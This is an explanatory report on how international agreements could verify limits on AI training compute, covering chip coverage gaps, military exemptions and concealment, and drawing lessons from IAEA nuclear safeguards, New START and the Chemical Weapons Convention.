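# Verification and Coverage in International Compute Governance, Including Military Exemptions

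## What a compute monitoring agreement would have to cover

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the machines that supply it. Researchers have proposed several international agreements under which states would limit the most capable AI systems and monitor hardware to see whether other states keep to the limits. Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement assesses whether another is complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for verification that detects violations early, before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliably, so that a violation would very probably be found. Both depend on how much of the world's computing the monitors can see. Military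 data centers, states outside the agreement and unreported facilities all reduce that share.

No international regime for monitoring compute exists, and the diplomacy of November 2026 dealt mostly with other matters. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to draw up a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report, described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. The next day, Guterres said states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, among other things, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Washington and Beijing had discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents in September,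 but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to the US Treasury Secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That account came alongside news of tighter US limits on China's access to advanced chips. None of this commits anyone to count chips or open a data center to inspection. The next UN meetings on AI are an informal General Assembly meeting on 15 December 2026 and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

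### Chips, data centers and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI, chiefly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example and also serves as a unit of computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Developers normally install AI chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings that provide electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. The connections must be fast because a large training run is far too much work for one chip, and the chips that share it must keep exchanging intermediate results. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could verify and enforce AI agreements, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock.

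The chips can be used for training or inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step until the model performs well on many examples. Inference runs the finished model to answer its users. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, according to the *Summary* of research on verification by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. The type of chip is therefore usually not enough to verify an owner's promise to use a data center only for inference.

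Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, performed from start to finish. Wasil and colleagues put the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a whole data center. An agreement can state its compute threshold, the level above which its rules apply, in either unit.

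### Why proposals monitor hardware

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone with a copy of the data or algorithms can make another and send it abroad, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard account of why this makes compute easier to govern. Large-scale training often requires thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so others may notice it. A government can keep chips from a user much more easily than it can keep away an algorithm or a finished model. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Production also depends on a small number of companies at several key steps, so regulators have few places to watch.

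The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, repeats these points and adds that compute is necessary, since the amount used to train the leading systems has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Ideally an inspector would examine the AI model itself, but current methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party, and even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Partly for this reason, the brief turns to hardware, since a party could verify the amount and location of compute, among other things, now or fairly soon.

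Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) collects objections to relying on it, including the researcher Sara Hooker's judgment that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A developer can distill a large model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it, and get comparable capabilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose through further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Developers can also improve results by using more compute at inference, for instance by letting a model reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole because it requires no additional training compute.

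These are good reasons to doubt that a small training run always yields a harmless model. They do less to weaken the main premise of hardware monitoring, that a group without many chips cannot train a very large model from scratch, because distillation and fine-tuning both start from an already trained model. If such a model is freely available, however, controlling chips comes too late to stop people from adapting it, and an agreement would need other rules for that case.

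### Training runs and data centers

Wasil and colleagues distinguish two violations that monitors would look for. The first is a forbidden training run, such as one above the FLOP threshold or without a required license. The second is a forbidden data center, which exceeds the agreed limit on computing capacity or on the network between its chips.

Checking the size of a data center takes different evidence from checking its training runs. Inspectors can walk through the building and count the chips, and satellites may detect the cooling equipment from outside. But a hall full of chips looks much the same whether they are training a new model or serving an old one, so to check training runs, inspectors need some record of what the chips did. Wasil and colleagues think that inspections will probably reveal unauthorized runs only if the agreement also requires chips that log their own activity.

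An agreement that made only one of these checks would be easy to evade. Under a cap on size alone, the owner of a data center just below the cap could train a model for a year instead of a month, or divide the work among several sites. MIRI warns that monitoring large data centers gives would-be cheaters a reason to split up their work this way. A FLOP threshold alone would not help monitors find data centers, and they could apply it only in the ones they already knew about.

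### Chips, users and states

Coverage is the share of relevant chips, users and states that a monitoring regime reaches. Drafters would have to define all three, starting with what counts as an AI chip. MIRI considers most general-purpose processors, and most graphics chips outside data centers, too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects states to widen the definition as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten also limit their analysis to specialized AI chips, and leave to further research whether consumer graphics chips could be used to violate an agreement. A narrow definition keeps monitoring manageable, because a broad one would mean tracking ordinary computers.

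Users are harder to identify than chips. They include the companies that own data centers, the customers who rent time in them, universities, intelligence agencies and armed forces. A record of who owns a chip does not show who is using it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer can avoid checks based on chip locations or shipping records by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. Cross-border rental also makes it important which states join an agreement, because it binds only those that do.

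Gaps in coverage compound. If an agreement covers 90% of the relevant chip types, 90% of the users of those chips and 90% of states, and the gaps are independent, it reaches only about 73% of the computing it was meant to cover. In practice the gaps are unlikely to be independent, because a state that expects to break the rules has a strong reason to seek a narrow definition of users or to stay out of the agreement.

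### Exemption, non-participation and concealment

Computing can fall outside an agreement by exemption, by non-participation or by concealment. Exempt compute is chips or sites that the parties have agreed not to monitor, for example because they are military. The other parties may know where the sites are, but they cannot see what the chips are doing. The boundary of a military exemption is hard to draw because the same model of chip can train a commercial chatbot or a system for selecting targets. Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, Xinhua reported.

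Non-participation covers states that never joined the agreement. They have no obligation to declare anything, so they are not violating it. Other states can monitor them through national technical means, such as satellites, which don't require their cooperation, and can refuse to sell them chips.

Concealment is a breach in which a party that has promised to declare its chips holds some back. Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough idea of how many chips could be concealed. They cite data from the research organization Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The failure to trace the other 4.5 million is not evidence of concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

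Each of these gaps needs a different remedy. The parties already know about an exemption and would have to narrow it by negotiation, but finding a hidden building takes detection tools such as better satellites, however carefully the treaty is worded. The gaps can also combine. For example, a government could buy chips for an exempt military program and move some of them to a secret civilian one, or a non-party could rent computing time to a party's developers.

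Koopmanschap and Barten start from the strict principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. This rules out large exemptions. A military cluster big enough for a forbidden training run would be as serious an omission as a hidden cluster of the same size, even if every party had agreed to exempt it. States might still accept the exemption if they couldn't reach an agreement without it, but they would then need some other reason to be confident about what happens inside the cluster.

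### How small a gap can matter

Whether a gap is large enough to matter depends on how much training the chips inside it could do. A simple formula gives the answer:

**training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds**

The calculation includes a share of peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The table assumes that an H100 has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (a rounded figure), achieves 40% of that peak, and runs for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. One chip then performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the table multiplies by the number of chips. The power figures extend Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about one kilowatt per chip. For comparison, the table includes the training compute of two real models, taken from *Does Distributed Training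 Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵.

| H100 chips | Training compute in 90 days | Power draw | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 5 × 10²² FLOP | 16 kilowatts | Two servers of eight chips each |
| 100 | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-meter container |
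| 1,000 | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 megawatt | Roughly DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10,000 | about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 megawatts | Slightly less than Llama 3.1-405B |
| 100,000 | about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 megawatts | About eight times Llama 3.1-405B |

On these assumptions, a thousand chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in three months. That is about one in 20,000 of the world's leading AI chips. A regime that covered 99% of them would still miss about 200,000. If those were all H100s and a single developer controlled them, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, about 16 times the total for Llama 3.1-405B. In practice, the missing 1% would probably be spread among many owners, but a military exemption may leave a large number of chips with one owner. A coverage percentage therefore means little without some idea of how concentrated the uncovered chips are.

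The threshold matters just as much. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching the limit in 90 days would take about 320 H100s at the low end and about 320,000 at the high end. An agreement with the high limit could tolerate many unaccounted-for clusters of a few thousand chips, but any one of them could exceed the low limit. Smaller clusters could also reach the low limit by running longer. A hundred chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slow but feasible for a government.

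These chip counts will fall over time as better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slowest rate, a result that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years. At the fastest, it would take three, though it is hard to believe that rate would last two years. The estimates vary too widely to plan around, but even at the slowest rate, the parties to an agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold and looking for smaller clusters. According to *The Closing Window*, the whole approach would probably fail once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

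## Nuclear safeguards, which exempt some military material

Nuclear safeguards are the records and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints an IAEA document from the 1960s, which says safeguards are needed because peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the technology for making weapons material. AI chips pose a similar problem, since civilian and military users can buy the same ones. The IAEA also has decades of experience with states that avoid inspection. The rules let states withdraw some military material, a few states never joined the safeguards system, and several members have hidden facilities.

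### Two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows parties that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their nuclear weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify as these "nuclear-weapon states". Every other party promises never to make nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards.

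According to the opening lines of the safeguards agreement between the IAEA and the UK government (2018), all parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty undertake to cooperate with safeguards, but only the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake to accept them on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". Britain and the other four nuclear-weapon states accept inspection by voluntary offer, so each decides which of its civilian plants to open. These offers had a commercial purpose, and Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that they eased widespread concern among the other states that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

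The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 (96%) had comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. The other eight were the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only at particular facilities. These eight are all the nuclear-armed states except North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty before it acquired weapons. An AI agreement that excused the United States and China in the same way could cover nearly every government and still miss most of the world's AI chips.

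### How inspectors check declared material

According to Baker, checking starts when a state with a comprehensive agreement declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and certain waste sites. The state also submits floor plans, which inspectors compare with the building during and after construction.

The next step is material accounting. The operator divides the facility into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically measures what is there. The standard text for comprehensive agreements, INFCIRC/153, requires the IAEA to state for each area how much material is missing from the accounts:

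**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 515, then 5 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", its estimate of how much material a state needs to make one weapon. The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, though Baker notes that critics think a weapon could take between half and an eighth as much. Measurement error also limits the method. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1% would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

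Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. If a container's seal is intact and the footage shows nobody opened it, the last measurement still holds. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

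Inspectors visit at intervals that depend on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon, typically one, three or twelve months, and add some visits at random. They also choose at random which containers to examine. If someone has tampered with D of N containers and inspectors check n of the N, the chance of finding at least one is roughly 1 − (1 − n/N)^D. In a store of 1,000 cans that each hold 2 kilograms of plutonium, a thief could get 8 kilograms by emptying four cans. Inspectors would have to check about 440 cans for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, but they could check each by weighing it quickly. The thief could instead take a tenth of the contents from 40 cans. Inspectors would then have the same chance with a sample of 56, but would need more sensitive instruments to notice the loss. They therefore combine rough checks of many containers with precise checks of a few.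 The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material, according to Baker.

When the figures do not add up, the IAEA asks the state for an explanation and may measure again or request wider access. If it cannot verify compliance, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, even without proof of diversion. Baker found that in practice it seems to do this only when there is fairly clear evidence of serious violations.

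All of these methods require access. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reported in September that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran and had done no field verification there for over six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it could no longer track Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

### The exemption in paragraph 14

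The NPT bans nuclear explosives and requires safeguards on peaceful activities, but a submarine reactor is neither an explosive nor, on the usual reading, a peaceful activity. The committee that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s started from the view that the NPT did not prohibit non-explosive military uses, according to VCDNP (2023), a non-proliferation research center in Vienna. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who considers the resulting paragraph 14 of the agreement a loophole, traces it mainly to Italy and Germany in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025).

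Under paragraph 14, a state that wants to use safeguarded material for a permitted military purpose must first inform the IAEA. The state must confirm that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that the material will not go into nuclear weapons while safeguards do not apply. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the exemption. During that time the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

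The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but only on matters such as timing and reporting. Under paragraph 14, the agreement cannot involve approval of the military activity or classified knowledge of it. The IAEA would therefore know how much uranium was in a country's submarine program, but not necessarily where it was or what condition it was in. New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, let inspectors into military sites.

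### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

No country has yet concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* (November 2026). Australia, Brazil and South Korea are trying to conclude one. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, and Brazil has been developing its own since the late 1970s. South Korea formally notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it intends to consult on an arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). All three countries plan to arm their submarines with conventional weapons only.

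Rauf objects that paragraph 14 creates a gap during which a state could divert fuel. Inspectors would lose their continuous record of the material, and countries with submarines would have lighter obligations than the rest. The danger is greatest if the fuel is weapon-grade uranium, which needs no further enrichment. South Korea says it will use uranium enriched to no more than 20%, while weapons typically use more than 90%. In The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*, Grossi says the main technical problem is making sure all the uranium that left harbor is still there when the submarine returns. He thinks a solid agreement would remove the concern, but expects the work to take a long time.

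China's objections are partly about who decides how the IAEA monitors submarine fuel. At the agency's Board of Governors on 18 November 2026, China's ambassador argued that the board and all member states should settle this for South Korea, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. He also called the project the second transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, after AUKUS. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements. The AUKUS governments had made the same case in September, in the British foreign ministry's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*. They added that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment level, subject to the relevant safeguards obligations. They promised that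 Australia's arrangement would go to the board once the IAEA's staff had agreed to it.

The wording of the NPT gives the AUKUS governments some support. Article III.2, quoted in a working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2000), forbids parties from supplying nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states "for peaceful purposes" unless it is under safeguards. Read literally, this condition covers fuel for a power station but not for a submarine. The drafting history is harder to check, because Rauf (2022) complained that the IAEA had inferred the right to non-explosive military use from the treaty and had cited negotiating records that the agency still kept closed. Even if the AUKUS governments are right about the law, Rauf's concern about losing track of the fuel remains.

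Brazil's dispute with the IAEA is mostly about secrecy. Brazilian officials fear that inspections would reveal sensitive details of the submarine, according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear* (2026), which carried a BBC interview with Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, head of the navy's nuclear program. Some at the IAEA would like Brazil to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but Rabello opposes it. He calls the program a peaceful use of nuclear energy, although the submarine is a warship. As of March 2026, the talks had no deadline, and Brazil had postponed the launch from 2024 to 2037.

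Australia had not reached an agreement by September 2026. South Korea held its first technical meeting with the IAEA on 8 October and expects talks to continue next year. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States would not supply fuel if the consultations went badly. This gives the supplier leverage that paragraph 14 does not give the IAEA. Brazil makes its own nuclear fuel, so no supplier has this leverage over it.

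### India's separation plan

India built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, so paragraph 14 doesn't apply to it. In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear trade if it separated its civilian facilities from its military ones. India's 2006 separation plan listed 22 power reactors of conventional types that were running or under construction. It called for 14 of them to be under safeguards by 2014, including six that already were or were due to be. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did India's fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and the reactors that made plutonium for its weapons. The 14 reactors made up about 65% of the generating capacity on the list.

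The plan's critics worried less about cheating at the 14 reactors than about how India would use its domestic uranium. India was short of uranium, and the deal let it buy foreign fuel for its safeguarded reactors and save its own uranium for weapons. In 2006 the physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana also warned about a large breeder reactor then under construction, which they estimated could produce about 130 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, or roughly 16 significant quantities. Ashley Tellis, who had advised the US government on the deal, replied that India already had enough uranium in the ground for any arsenal it might want and had shown no wish to build the largest one possible.

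The disagreement is about whether uranium supply was limiting India's weapons program. If it was, each imported ton freed a domestic ton for military use, but if the limit was reprocessing capacity or political choice, imports changed little. Inspectors could not settle the question, because all the imported fuel could stay in its proper reactors either way.

Chips allow the same substitution. A government could move civilian work onto newly bought, monitored chips and hand its older, unmonitored ones to the military. The monitored data centers would pass every inspection while the exempt clusters grew. To prevent this, an agreement would have to cap the total number of exempt chips.

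### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been inspecting for years.

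A declaration is correct if the material it lists is there, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether declarations were correct. Baker cites experts who think this was because the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, or believed that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, but these experts offer little evidence for either explanation. Libya, Syria and Iran built secret facilities under comprehensive agreements without the IAEA noticing. Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under a comprehensive agreement. Inspections may well have deterred diversion, but they also gave would-be violators a reason to use secret facilities instead.

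Governments responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a template the IAEA adopted in 1997 that states can add to their existing agreements. A state with a protocol must declare far more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere else, for instance by wiping surfaces for uranium particles. If a state can't grant access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA another way.

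Longer declarations are useful even when a state lies, because it has to keep more statements consistent. Syria, which had no Additional Protocol, said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but according to the shipping documents, the barite was for filtering acid. The IAEA later concluded that a building Israel had bombed in Syria was very likely a secret reactor. Chip purchases also leave invoices and shipping records that investigators could compare with a state's declaration.

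Baker found that the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure but has rarely been tested. Iran is the only known case of a state that appeared to be pursuing weapons while it had a protocol in operation, and it denies doing so. Environmental samples from three suspect sites there contained man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The IAEA had learned of at least some of the sites from other governments. Baker considers such tips irreplaceable because the agency has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret facilities.

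The protocol is also voluntary. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force in 2024. The planned nuclear cooperation deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not require one, according to nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (2026), a repost of a report from The New Arab. Even with a protocol, the IAEA needs time to conclude that a state's declaration is complete. According to an EU statement to the board (2026), the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

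### From uranium to chips

Accounting is the easiest safeguards method to transfer to chips, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Plutonium in a processing plant is a powder or a liquid, and every measurement of it has some error. If a data center declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing or fake, inspectors who check 230 at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one. With this modest effort, they would probably detect the loss of enough H100s to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in three months.

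Undeclared chips are harder to find than undeclared uranium. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and particles of them can remain in a building after the owner has removed everything else. Chips leave no comparable residue. If a government emptied a secret data center before an inspection, inspectors might find little more than cooling equipment and a large power connection.

The largest difference between nuclear material and chips is how quickly their use can change. A state needs time to turn reactor fuel into a bomb, so inspectors can count the material, leave and come back a month later. A data center operator can switch a chip from answering users to training a new model in minutes, then switch it back before the next visit, and counting or weighing the chips would not reveal the change. A seal can show that nobody has touched a chip in storage, but a working chip has to keep exchanging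 data, so monitors would need a continuous record of its activity from equipment they could trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this equipment does not have to be tamper-proof as long as it reveals tampering, and the IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

An exemption modeled on paragraph 14 would therefore protect less in an AI agreement than in a nuclear one. Inspectors can try to measure whether any of a submarine's fuel is missing when it returns to safeguards, but counting the chips that return from military use wouldn't show whether they had trained a forbidden model, and the military could keep a copy of it. The requirement to report exempt quantities would still be useful, because other states could estimate how much training an exempt cluster could do if they knew how many chips it held. The blanket military exemptions in some AI laws include no such requirement.

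Baker is fairly optimistic about AI treaties, provided that states prepare for them. He argues that, for large training runs on specialized chips with verification mechanisms, the main obstacles would resemble ones that states have already overcome. Nearly all states, for example, disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities and let inspectors work close to sensitive equipment. The IAEA's verification budget was only about $150 million in 2022, and Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same or less. To prepare, he recommends developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets and setting up a limited inspection system that states could expand quickly.

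The nuclear record supports the political half of this argument better than the technical half. It shows that states will admit inspectors and cameras when they take a danger seriously, though Baker warned in 2023 that AI security was still a fairly low priority. It can't show that chips will report their own work accurately, because nuclear inspectors never had to rely on anything similar. Safeguards began as a limited system and did become much stronger, but only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb, and the Additional Protocol came about 25 years after the first comprehensive agreements. Over such a period, better algorithms would greatly reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore need the power to search for undeclared sites from the beginning.

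## New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let inspectors into military sites

States sometimes let inspectors into military sites despite the need for secrecy. For nine years, the United States and Russia inspected each other's missile, submarine and bomber bases under New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors watched armies destroy their stocks of poison gas. Neither treaty has an equivalent of paragraph 14, which lets states withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military use. Governments accepted the inspections partly because the rules limited what inspectors could learn.

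### Counting warheads under covers

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two governments exchanged data on their weapons, launchers and bases twice a year. Each notified the other and updated a shared database whenever it moved a missile between declared facilities. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the owner to apply the identifier with its own technology and barred later changes. An inspector at a base could read a missile's identifier and look up whether the missile was supposed to be there.

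New START let each side make 18 short-notice inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) lists ten "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" inspections, at sites with only non-deployed weapons. By February 2023 the two countries had made 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Inspections had stopped in March 2020, so the total is close to the 324 that both sides would have reached by using their full quotas for nine years.

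A Type One inspection let inspectors check how many warheads a missile carried. Once the inspectors had named a base, the host had an hour to freeze it, so that no missile could leave, no silo could open, and nobody could start adding or removing warheads. The host then told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and they chose one missile to check. At a silo, they confirmed the location by satellite navigation and watched the crew open the lid. The crew could prepare the missile's front section out of sight in a separate room, but the inspectors first searched the room for other warheads and then watched or sealed the exits. The crew could also cover each warhead. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from within five meters.

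Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but the chance of detecting a violation grew with repeated visits. If a country had loaded extra warheads onto 10% of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles. Thirty checks, or three years' worth, would have had a 96% chance.

A cheat might also disguise a warhead as some harmless object on the front section. The host could answer this suspicion with a neutron detector, since nuclear warheads give off neutrons. Its escorts measured the background radiation at least 50 meters from the missile, and the annex set the highest reading that a non-nuclear object could give:

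**limit = background count + 4 × √**

With a background of 100 counts, the limit would be 140. Random counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, or about 10 here, so chance alone would very rarely push a non-nuclear object over the limit. The test could therefore reliably show whether an object raised the count above background, and it revealed almost nothing else. The annex did not provide for measuring the warheads themselves, because their radiation could have revealed details of their design.

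New START inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had declared, and each country relied on its satellites to look for others. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage. It also omitted tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more than the United States, and a senior US official called this an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

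### How the inspections ended

The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States gave notice in August 2022 that it intended to resume them, Russia temporarily exempted all of its facilities. Russia argued that travel and visa restrictions were keeping its own inspectors out of the United States. The treaty permitted temporary exemptions, but the United States replied that the clause was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities. An AI agreement with a similar clause would need to limit how many sites a state could exempt at once, and for how long.

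President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, saying Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites. His foreign ministry accused Washington of openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, withheld its own data and later stopped most notifications. It also stopped facilitating inspections on American territory, according to the U.S. State Department (2023).

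The loss of inspections mattered most for the warhead limit. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* quotes the State Department's conclusion that losing them threatened America's ability to verify the number of deployed Russian warheads. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* predicted that each side would become less confident in that number over time. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads are on a missile. Similarly, they can reveal a data center but not what its chips are doing.

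New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and later said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The Kremlin said both sides saw a need for talks as soon as possible, but in August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source saying there was no dialogue.

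Washington also wants China in any new treaty, but China refuses on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States and China, which have the most AI chips, therefore have no nuclear inspection arrangement with each other that an AI agreement could build on.

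### Chemical weapons and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 parties to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances. A military exemption would have defeated the treaty, because armies owned the weapons. The convention instead counts a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Some permitted purposes are military, such as testing gas masks.

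Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an army may keep a little nerve agent for research on protection, but the facility that makes it is open to inspection. The convention also limits each state to a total of one metric ton of the most dangerous chemicals for all permitted purposes. India's nuclear separation plan, by contrast, put no limit on the material outside safeguards. An AI agreement could similarly let armed forces use a limited number of AI chips for agreed purposes, and preserve inspectors' right to check how many chips they have and how they use them.

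The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its staff have worked at military depots for years, and in 2023 they confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 metric tons of chemical weapons that parties had declared.

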